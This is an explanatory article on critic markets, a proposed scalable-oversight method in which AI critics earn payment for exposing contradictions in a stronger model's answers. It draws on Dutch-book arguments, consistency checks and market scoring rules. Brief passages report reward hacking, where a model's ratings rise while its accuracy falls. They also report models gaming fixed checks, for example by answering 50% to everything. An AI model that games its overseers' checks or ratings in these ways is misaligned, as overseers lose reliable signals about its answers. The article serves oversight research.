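# Paying AI critics to find contradictions in a stronger model's answers

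## Checking answers without an answer key

A critic market is a proposed way to check an AI model's answers when its overseers cannot verify them directly. Other AI models, the critics, earn a reward for showing that the stronger model's answers contradict one another. The idea combines an old argument from the philosophy of probability, which links consistent belief to betting, with AI safety research on how people can supervise systems more capable than they are.

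Suppose engineers ask the stronger model about a new bridge design. In one session, it estimates a 60% chance that the bridge will fail within 50 years. In a separate session, with no access to the first, it estimates a 60% chance that the bridge will not fail within 50 years. Nobody has the ground truth, meaning the correct answer known independently of the models involved, and nobody will have it for decades. But the bridge must either fail in that time or not, so the two chances should add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so at least one estimate is wrong. Someone who knows nothing about bridges can spot this contradiction, but can't tell from it which estimate is wrong.

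### Why ratings stop working

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. As Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, this relies on the rater's ability to judge the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that once a model's answers are too hard for its raters to judge, ratings can reward answers that merely look good, including misleading and flattering ones. Finding feedback that still works at that point is the problem of *scalable oversight*, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

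Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, produced the effect under controlled conditions at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using ratings from a weaker model that was given each solution but no answer key. The researchers kept the key so they could check the ratings against it. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the ratings kept rising. When the key was used as the reward, accuracy reached 77%. A developer without the key would have seen only the rising ratings and had no reason to stop. The rater in this experiment was a model, and people may be harder to fool, but the mechanism requires only a rater who repeats the same mistakes.

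Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, which helps the weaker side. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example of recognising a name on a list, which is easier than recalling it. Many computing problems also have solutions that are far quicker to check than to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions. Judged against human annotators' verdicts, all three verified a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's critic models caught more bugs in code than the human contractors paid to review it.

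*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says models are usually better at judging answers than at producing them, but it cites a study in which models were better at writing checks for a program's output than at telling which checks were correct. So someone running a critic market can't assume that the critics are good at finding contradictions.

Contradictions are among the easier faults to confirm, because a critic need only point to a few answers and the rule they break. Proving that a large set of answers contains no contradiction is harder. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) explains that testing every group of answers up to some fixed size is feasible, but deciding whether the whole set is consistent is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Critics are therefore paid to search for contradictions, and overseers should not expect the search to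 be exhaustive.

### A bet that wins either way

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that a clever bettor could take money from anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, whatever happened. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the argument its exact form in 1937. In the bridge example, treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement turns out true. The model should then be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket on failure and 0.60 for a ticket on no failure. A trader sells it both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so the trader pays out 1.00 and keeps 0.20 either way. If both answers had been 40%, the trader would have bought the two tickets from the model for 0.80 and collected 1.00.

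Economists call a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices *arbitrage*, and philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees such a profit a *Dutch book*. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states de Finetti's theorem: probabilities for a finite list of events agree with some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. Probabilities that meet this condition are *coherent*. Answers that violate it contain an *exploitable inconsistency*, and the profit a trader can guarantee is a natural measure of its size.

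To compute that measure, Andrews and Sarkar list the possible outcomes and let M(i, j) be 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and 0 otherwise. A stake b(i) on event i, at the model's stated probability p(i), earns b(i) × (M(i, j) − p(i)) in outcome j. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The measure is the largest profit that a trader can secure in the worst outcome when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1:

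max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ b(i) × (M(i, j) − p(i)) ], with Σᵢ |b(i)| ≤ 1

In the bridge example, the trader stakes half a unit against each statement and secures 0.10, which is the earlier 0.20 divided over two tickets. This is also the distance to coherence, because any repair must move at least one of the two answers by 0.10 or more.

Some Dutch books show up only when more than two answers are compared. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a share's next-day return a 0.4000 probability of landing in one band, 0.3833 of landing in the neighbouring band, and 0.8167 of landing in either. Any two of these figures are compatible, but all three together are not, because the first two add up to only 0.7833. A trader can use the discrepancy to lock in about 0.011 per unit staked.

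Their tests covered 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, with 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of share and date. They asked each question in a fresh session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least, and the researchers could compute it without waiting for any share price. When they later compared it with accuracy, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For the model they studied most closely, a remark in the prompt about having had coffee that morning made the answers less coherent. Asking that model all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence, which is why the bridge case uses separate sessions. Share returns are a narrow subject, and the profits measure the coherence of a model's answers, not what it "really" believes.

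Training itself may produce such pairs. Dragonevskiy imagines a body of text by two authors, one who always asserts a statement and one who always denies it, where style gives a weak clue to who is writing. Suppose the statement is that the bridge will fail, and an alarmed tone points to the first author with probability 0.6 and a calm tone to the second with the same probability. A perfect predictor of this text puts the chance of failure at 0.6 when the question sounds alarmed and at 0.4 when it sounds calm. This reproduces the bridge pair, with its sure profit of 0.20, and more text of the same kind would not remove it. The predictor is right that style is evidence about the author in this text, but an engineer wants to know whether the bridge will fail, and the tone of the engineer's question is no evidence about that.

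### Scores, markets and a judge

Betting exposes answers that do not fit together, but rewarding a single honest forecast requires a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their real probability. Let q be the stated probability of an event. The logarithmic rule gives log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. The Brier score is a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. If an engineer believes the probability of failure is 0.6 and reports 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Saying 0.9 to sound decisive raises it to 0.33. For a real belief p, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Brier score for its forecasting tests and notes that misreporting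 can only worsen the expected score.

Incoherent answers incur a larger total penalty under the same score. Whatever happens to the bridge, one of the two 60% answers incurs a penalty of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Two answers of 50% would total 0.50. Dragonevskiy, extending an earlier theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues, proves that moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent ones lowers the total Brier penalty in every possible outcome, though any single answer may get worse. In practice, greater consistency may not bring greater accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built a forecaster that arbitraged its own answers against each other. It became more consistent on the checks they had optimised it for, but no more accurate.

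Prediction markets, like scoring rules, need an outcome. A *prediction market* trades contracts whose payoff depends on an event. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a common design in which a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 60%. Traders who think the price is too low buy contracts, which pushes it up. Some markets have a *market maker*, a party or program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of a trade. The final step, *settlement*, decides what each bet pays, and it requires someone to verify what happened. According to *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), a basic limit of prediction markets is that they require an event with an outside answer that arrives at a known date.

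A contract on the bridge would stay open for half a century, and it might never settle if the city rejects the design. The trader who sold both tickets can settle the same afternoon, because the profit is 0.20 whatever happens. This is why contradictions are attractive to anyone who lacks an answer key, since logic is enough to find them without knowing the outcome.

Comparing a model's answers with each other can replace an answer key only when the conflict between them is plain. Suppose the model says in one answer that the steel will not corrode appreciably and in another recommends frequent inspections for corrosion. It takes judgement to decide whether the second answer contradicts the first or is ordinary caution. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* for questions of this sort in 2018. In a debate, two AI models argue against each other, and a judge, who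 may know less than either, decides which has the better case. As Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the idea, a model has a reason to tell the truth if it knows that its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly.

### The loop of a critic market

With these tools, the overseers of the bridge model could repeat the following steps. They ask the overseen model, the stronger model under examination, a question and a batch of related questions, each in its own session. Several critics search the answers for a set that cannot all be true. One critic files a claim citing the two 60% answers and the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1. Simple arithmetic can settle this claim, but a claim about the corrosion answers would need a judge. A critic whose claim stands receives a payment that grows with the size of the contradiction, and a false claim must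 carry a penalty, or critics would challenge everything. The overseen model then reconsiders its answers, or training penalises it for the contradiction, and the next round starts from answers that are harder to fault. However, the model could remove the contradiction just by changing both figures to 50%, which would tell the overseers nothing about the bridge.

No system in published research up to late 2026 appears to run this whole loop, with several critics competing over free-form answers, although a company could have built one without publishing it. Dragonevskiy comes closest. A trader program looks for guaranteed profits in a model's probabilities, and training penalises the model by the amount the trader could win. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the typical guaranteed profit from betting on statements and their denials to 0.0015, compared with 0.28 after ordinary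 training, with no loss of factual accuracy. An earlier version also rewarded correct answers to factual questions, but it had no Brier penalty tying the probabilities the trader bet against to known facts, and half its runs failed. Some of those models settled on 50% for everything, and others on extreme answers that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. The experiments used one trader at a time, models of at most 7 billion parameters and sentences built from templates, so it is unknown how well the method would work on ordinary prose.

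Other systems train models with critics that look for errors of any kind. In Kenton and colleagues' debate version, a single critic, which is a copy of the solver, argues against each solution and receives 1 − r when the solver receives r. This slowed the decline in accuracy. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a code-writing model together with an auditor that flags faulty code, adjusting both models' rewards during training. They cut invented or unfounded output by as much as 52%. Their analysis also suggests a risk for any critic market. As the overseen model improves, an auditor finds fewer errors while the cost of looking stays the same, so the reward for looking shrinks just as the remaining errors become harder to find.

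Market mechanisms also exist in partial form. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) runs a version of Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal *AI safety via market making*, in which one model tries to shift another's probability by argument. The experiment used only prompting, a single trader, and questions with known answers. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) presents a working server where sellers can offer information, including fact-checks, to buyers, who may also pay for advice on what to buy. *TRUST* (2026) describes a network of auditors, some of them AI models, who must put down a deposit before checking anything. None of the three pays rival critics to find contradictions and then corrects the overseen model.

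Building a complete system, which is still missing, starts with deciding which contradictions count and how much to pay for each, then finding them and training critics to find them. It also requires settling the claims that need a judge, and paying critics for changing the judge's mind or by comparing their reports. The remaining tasks are to prevent collusion and shared blind spots, test the market with known errors, and work out what it means when critics find nothing. The sections below cover these tasks in order.

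## Deciding which contradictions count

The two 60% answers about the bridge break a rule that nobody disputes. Before paying critics, overseers have to decide which other rules the answers must follow and how large a violation must be to earn a payment. If there are too few rules, most errors go unnoticed, and if the rules are too loose, critics get paid for differences that come from wording or chance.

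### One relation for the questions, another for the answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define a consistency check as a pair of relations. The first, R, holds between questions, for example when one question is the denial of the other. The second, S, must then hold between the answers, which in this example means that the two probabilities add up to 1. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, the check is:

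R(x₁, …, xₙ) implies S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

As with the bridge, a violation means that at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. They run a program on several related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be.

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks for forecasts. The table shows eight of them, where p(A) is the probability the model outputs for A.

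| Check | Rule | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | It rains tomorrow; it does not rain tomorrow |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(B) if A and B mean the same | The shop is shut on Monday; the shop is not open on Monday |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | Ten centimetres of snow fall tonight; some snow falls tonight |
| And | max(p(A) + p(B) − 1, 0) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) | Ann comes to dinner; Ben comes; both come |
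| Or | max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B)) | Ann comes; Ben comes; at least one of them comes |
| And/or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | Ann comes; Ben comes; at least one comes; both come |
| Conditional probability | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | It rains on Saturday; the match is cancelled if it rains; it rains and the match is cancelled |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | You are late for work; the buses are on strike; you are late if they strike; you are late if they do not |

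Of the remaining two rules, one splits "A or B" into A and "B without A", and the other extends the conditional rule to a chain of three events. Some rules fix an exact value, and others only a range. If Ann comes with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.7, the chance that both come can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected evidence rule fixes an exact value. Suppose a model gives a strike a probability of 0.5, and gives you a 0.8 probability of being late if it happens and 0.2 if it does not. Your overall chance of being late must then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the model contradicts itself if it answers 0.7.

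### How the pipeline builds a check

Paleka and colleagues automated turning ordinary forecasting questions into checks. They took more than 500 base questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, of which 242 passed a language model's test for clear wording and criteria. A language model wrote another 2,621 from news articles and 1,000 about events up to 2028.

GPT-4o then wrote the related questions, with detailed conditions for counting each as true. Combining base questions at random produces odd questions, such as one about SpaceX's value in 2030 given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. A language model therefore scored 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call rejected any set that lacked the intended logical form, such as one whose second question did not negate the first. The forecasting model then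 received each question separately, as in the bridge example.

The researchers counted a violation when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving a statement a probability of 50% and its denial 60%. On questions from the forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, violated 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 65% of the and/or checks. It violated 27% of the consequence checks and 24% of the "and" checks. These figures don't show which checks are harder, because the first three require the answers to satisfy an equation, while the last two require only an inequality, which allows a wider range of answers.

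### What newer models get wrong

By late 2026 o1-mini is an old model, and the evidence on its successors is mixed. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search. The average squared gap on negation pairs was 0.047, or a typical gap of about 0.22. For sets of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, the sum of the probabilities typically differed from 1 by about 0.47. These gaps are larger than the one in the bridge example, though squared averages give large errors extra weight and separate searches may have turned up different evidence for each question.

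*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) examined Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, such as one sentence implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. When asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14.

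Qwen's result depended on how the researchers measured its probabilities. When they used the model's probability of beginning its reply with "yes", the average gap was 0.293, and the model rejected both a statement and its denial in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write down a probability, the average gap fell to 0.122, and the model more often made the opposite mistake, accepting both statements in 47 pairs and rejecting both in 10. A check therefore has to specify how to obtain the answer as well as what to ask.

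Other tests found few errors. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on simple links between outcomes of one event, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

Rules that tie more answers together tend to reveal more inconsistency. Jev's average error rose from 0.064 on pairs to 0.141 on triples, though Li and colleagues trace both figures largely to Jev putting single labels too high, an error that a triple counts three times. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern with share returns. Adding questions about two shares jointly raised the guaranteed profit against the model GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024 per unit staked, more than the baseline profit of 0.0021. As models improve, critics will probably earn less from checking an answer against its negation and more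 from checking combinations of answers.

### Chess, courts and code

Checks also work outside forecasting. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program already far stronger than its overseers, which rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating a board without pawns, swapping the two players' positions, or playing the only legal move should not change the rating. Playing the program's own recommended move should barely change it.

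The researchers tested rotations and reflections on 200,000 random positions, and each of the other rules on 400,000 positions from a database of games. Ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the rotation tests, 0.2% of the recommended-move tests and 0.05% of the forced-move tests. In one position from a master-level game, the program made a contradiction that a beginner could spot: it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. When the program searched eight times as many positions, failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

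The rules in the legal experiments were less strictly logical. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects and on altered versions of each suspect's criminal record. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. The rule that more crimes should not help a suspect is a judgement about fairness, so overseers would have to agree on it before paying critics to find breaches. In another experiment, the researchers reworded one fact in each of 500 human rights cases. Rewording a random fact seldom changed the model's decision, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings that no human rights violation had occurred.

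Computer code can be checked with a round trip. In *InverseCoder* (2024), a model writes a program from instructions, describes the program in words, and writes a second program from that description. The two programs should behave alike, which tests can check, but a mismatch does not show whether the description or the second program is wrong. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) uses a related check, in which models run a procedure forwards and then try to recover the original input from the result. Models failed systematically, even with advanced prompts, extra training or a chance to reflect on their answers.

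A model can also pass this kind of check without understanding anything. *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models gave nearly the same summary of a program after edits that completely changed what the program did. Such models would easily pass a test that requires the same summary for equivalent programs. Overseers can guard against this by pairing every check that requires the same answer with one that requires a different answer.

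### Cycles of preference

Overseers may also ask a model to choose between options rather than give a probability. If the model prefers design A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists this rule, called *transitivity*, among the conditions for ranking options by a consistent measure of value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule applies only when the first two choices form a chain. If the model prefers both A and C to B, it can prefer either A or C to the other without violating the rule.

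A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that drains its money. Starting with C, it would pay a little each time to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes measures of how much money a trader could extract this way.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each made 12 sets of moral choices. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking, and GPT-5.2 did best with 10 of its 12. But a model with a cycle in its choices may still have stable views. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. If it uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

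Whether to pay a critic for finding such a cycle depends on the question the model was asked. If an engineer asks which of several bridges is most likely to stand, at least one of the model's rankings is wrong, and the engineer gets whichever one the model happened to use. A cycle about which bridge looks best may contain no factual error.

### Questions that differ in meaning

A consistency check is invalid if its questions aren't related in the way the check assumes. For example, a check might treat "the train will be late" and "the train will not arrive on time" as paraphrases, but if the train is cancelled, the second is true and the first arguably isn't. A model that reads the questions carefully could therefore give the second a higher probability without contradicting itself.

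Forecasting questions come with long conditions, which can differ from the title in ways that are easy to miss. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, the title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but under the detailed conditions a landing up to 31 December 2030 counts. A critic who read only the title would write a denial with a different deadline.

Yuan and colleagues measured how well a filter catches these faults. Their language-model judge approved 1,580 of 1,581 generated negations, but only 369 of 404 sets meant to list every possible outcome exactly once. They then read 50 approved sets of each kind and found no mistakes, but with samples that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a market that settles thousands of claims could make many wrong payments, particularly if critics look for faulty sets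 that the judge approves.

Even a correctly worded test may flag contradictions that should not count. Li and colleagues denied a label in two equivalent ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Jev's answers to the two differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its whole negation error, so part of what looks like faulty logic may be sensitivity to phrasing. Andrews recommends testing consistency within a single assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because answers given in different roles need not agree. Fluri and colleagues warn that a prediction can change its own outcome. If the city reinforces the bridge after reading a 60% estimate of failure, a lower estimate in the next session does not contradict the first.

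### Allowing for chance

Language models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so exact rules are too strict. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four inequalities on probabilities estimated with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. At most 0.206% of cases satisfied all four exactly in any combination of model and subject, so a market that paid for every deviation would pay in almost every case.

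Paleka and colleagues' *frequentist metric* sets a tolerance by calculating how far a sound but imprecise forecaster could stray by chance. Imagine a forecaster who runs a perfect simulation of the world 400 times and reports the share of runs in which an event occurs. If the true probability is p, the reports vary around p with variance p(1 − p)/400. Separate reports on an event and its denial will therefore seldom add up to exactly 1. For two such answers a and b, the score is:

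v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The numerator is the gap, and the denominator grows with the variation expected from chance. The 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair counts as a contradiction if v exceeds 0.129, a threshold the imagined forecaster would cross about once in 100 pairs.

Answers of 50% and 59% score 0.128 and just pass, while 50% and 60% score 0.143 and fail. The bridge answers score 0.29. Answers of 1% and 89% add up to ten points less than 100%, and 50% and 60% to ten points more, but the first pair scores 0.30 because random variation changes a nearly certain answer very little. The researchers derived a similar formula for each of their checks, so all the scores are on one scale.

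The 400 runs reflect a choice about how strict to be, not a measurement of any model. Li and colleagues measured the variation directly by asking Jev every question twice. Chance alone would have produced an average gap of 0.013, a fifth of the gap they observed. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 the same questions four times and concluded that randomness explained less than 20% of the large violations. They add that a model that often contradicts itself by chance should not be trusted with high-stakes decisions either.

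Competition makes chance a bigger problem, because critics choose which pairs to report. A critic who tries 1,000 pairs on the imagined forecaster can expect about ten to cross the limit, and could report those ten as contradictions. Overseers can ask the cited questions again in new sessions and pay only if the contradiction recurs. But critics would then usually not be paid for finding a serious error that appears in one session out of fifty.

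### A fixed list or checks invented by critics

A published list of checks is easy to run and leaves little room for dispute, but a model can learn the list. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. The forecaster they built to arbitrage its own answers did not reliably improve on checks they had not chosen for it. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its denial, which cut large negation errors from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but large errors on a rule about conditional probabilities rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

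Training on real outcomes does not fully fix inconsistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), it reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's overall inconsistency by 15% but made its negation errors 46% worse.

Yuan and colleagues had more success. They trained a second model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, using penalties for inconsistency, a score for accuracy and the written reasoning behind each forecast. Inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. The Brier penalty fell by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. Their tests used the same three kinds of rule as the training, so they don't show how well the revised forecasts would follow other kinds of rule.

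For probabilities, overseers can replace the list of rules with the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. Andrews points out that if this profit is zero, those answers will pass any other test of coherence. The model can still fail when someone asks about another event, so the critic's task becomes choosing which questions to ask.

The way test cases are chosen can greatly affect which contradictions are found. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random chess positions with a search that kept altering positions to increase the inconsistency, they found up to nine times as many severe failures, though fewer mild ones. Paleka and colleagues propose a similar method for forecasts, with an opposing model writing checks designed to make the forecaster fail.

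It is harder for a model to prepare for critics who invent their own checks, but their claims are also harder to settle. A critic has to show that the questions are related as claimed and that the answers break the rule the critic is applying. When the answers are probabilities, arithmetic settles the second point, but the first may need a judge. Overseers could limit disputes by letting critics write any questions but requiring them to cite a rule from a published list. This would exclude contradictions that fit no listed rule, such as the one about corrosion.

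## Turning a contradiction into a payment

A critic can use a listed rule to show that two answers contradict each other, but the rule doesn't determine the payment. The payment could be the profit from treating the answers as prices and betting against them, which was 0.20 per pair of tickets for the bridge. However, the critic could increase that profit by selling more pairs, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a bookmaker whose prices are inconsistent and never change can lose an unlimited amount. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this by capping the total stake. Paleka and colleagues instead assume a market maker whose prices shift with every trade, so the critic can make no further profit once the prices are consistent.

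### Paying for a change in price

Their market maker follows the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which Robin Hanson set out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). A scoring rule can reward one forecaster for an honest probability, but it does not combine the views of several. An ordinary betting market does combine them, but only if people turn up who want to take opposite sides. Under Hanson's rule, the market displays a current probability for each outcome, and anyone may change it. When the outcome is clear, a trader who moved the probability of what actually happened from p_old to p_new receives:

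β × (log p_new − log p_old)

The logarithm is natural, and β is a positive number that the market's operator chooses. Most authors call it b, but β avoids confusion with the answers a and b used later.

Suppose a market on whether the bridge will fail opens at 50% with β = 1. One critic raises the probability to 60%, and a second raises it to 80%. If the bridge fails, the first earns log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and the second earns log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. If it stands, the first loses 0.22 and the second loses 0.69, because they lowered the probability of the outcome that occurred. A logarithmic scoring rule in effect pays each critic, so a critic who thinks only about the current trade does best by moving the price to the probability they actually believe.

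The operator's total cost does not depend on how many people trade. Each trader's new price is the next trader's old price, so the terms in between cancel. In the example, the operator pays log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the bridge fails, the same as if one critic had moved the price from 0.5 to 0.8. If there are n possible outcomes and each opens at a probability of 1/n, the operator loses at most β log n, or 0.69β for two outcomes. This happens when traders push the correct outcome to 1.

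The same rule can also run as a shop that sells tickets, each paying 1 if its outcome occurs. In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) give the formula. Let qᵢ be the number of tickets sold so far on outcome i. The *cost function* is:

C(q) = β log Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/β)

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/β) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 1.

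With β = 1, two outcomes and no tickets sold, C is log 2 = 0.69 and both prices are 0.50. A critic who buys 0.405 tickets on failure raises their price to 0.60 and C to 0.92, and so pays 0.22. If the bridge fails, the tickets pay 0.405, a profit of 0.18. If it stands, the critic loses the 0.22. The critic gains or loses the same amounts as before, but pays in advance. Hossain and colleagues recommend this form partly because the operator does not have to collect debts from traders who guessed badly. With a larger β, moving a price takes more money, as *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) explains, and moving it in the right direction earns more.

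### The largest guaranteed profit

Critics need a payment that does not depend on the bridge's fate. Paleka and colleagues imagine a separate market for each question, opening at the probability the model gave, with β = 1. A critic may move any of the prices. The *arbitrage metric*, V, is the largest profit that the critic can be sure of:

V = max over new prices of [ min over possible outcomes of Σᵢ log(new probability of the result on question i / model's probability of that result) ]

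The minimum is taken only over logically possible outcomes. Critics profit because they don't have to prepare for a world in which the bridge both fails and does not fail.

For a statement P and its denial, the formula can be worked out by hand. Let a be the model's probability for P and b its probability for not-P. The critic moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. If P is true, the first market pays log(p/a). In the second market, the result is that not-P is false. The model gave that result a probability of 1 − b and the critic raised or lowered it to p, so this market pays log(p/(1 − b)). Adding the two markets gives:

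- if P is true: 2 log p − log(a(1 − b))
- if P is false: 2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)b)

Raising p increases the first total and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is greatest when they are equal. That happens when:

p/(1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b)

Solving for p and substituting it into either total gives:

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The expression inside the logarithm equals 1 when a and b add up to 1, so coherent answers earn the critic nothing. Otherwise it is less than 1 and V is positive. For the two 60% answers, the expression is 2 × √0.24 = 0.980, which gives V = 0.041. The critic moves both prices to 50%. Whatever happens with the bridge, the critic loses 0.182 in one market and gains 0.223 in the other.

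Paleka and colleagues set their threshold for a violation at answers of 50% and 60%, which give V = 0.010. Answers of 89% and 1% give 0.057, more than five times as much, although both totals are ten points away from 100%. The logarithmic rule pays for proportional changes, and ten points is a much larger proportional change near 0% or 100%. If P is the statement that the bridge will stand, a model that answers 50% and 60% puts the chance of failure at 50% in one session and 60% in the other. A model that answers 89% and 1% puts it at 11% and then 1%. An engineer who multiplies the chance of failure by the number of people on the bridge would then get eleven times as many expected deaths from the first session as from the second.

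*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives an approximation that makes the effect easier to see. For small gaps, V is close to (a + b − 1)² / ((1 − a + b)(1 + a − b)). The numerator is 0.01 for both pairs, but the denominator is 0.99 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

The critic can profit without finding the best price exactly. If a model assigns probabilities of 70% and 40% to two paraphrases of the same question, the best common price is 55.5%, which guarantees a profit of 0.095. Paleka and colleagues calculate that any common price between 52.9% and 57.6% guarantees some profit.

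The metric also measures violations of different rules on the same scale. Suppose a model gives rain an 80% chance, cancellation of the match a 50% chance if it rains, and a 60% chance to both happening. The first two answers imply 40% for the third. If it stays dry, the market on cancellation given rain is void and pays nothing, but the guaranteed profit is still 0.041, the same as for the bridge. Paleka and colleagues derive formulas for negation, paraphrase and conditional probability, and compute the metric numerically for the other checks. Across all ten checks, o1-mini's answers allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.06, which is more than for the bridge pair, although a few extreme cases can pull up an average.

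### A loss the model could have avoided

A guaranteed profit for the critic is a sensible basis for payment only if it is related to how good the answers are. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove that any incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, and that coherent probabilities have no such alternative. Dragonevskiy later extended this theorem, which holds for every continuous proper scoring rule that adds up a penalty for each answer. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later theorems that still require continuity but don't require the rule to add up separate penalties.

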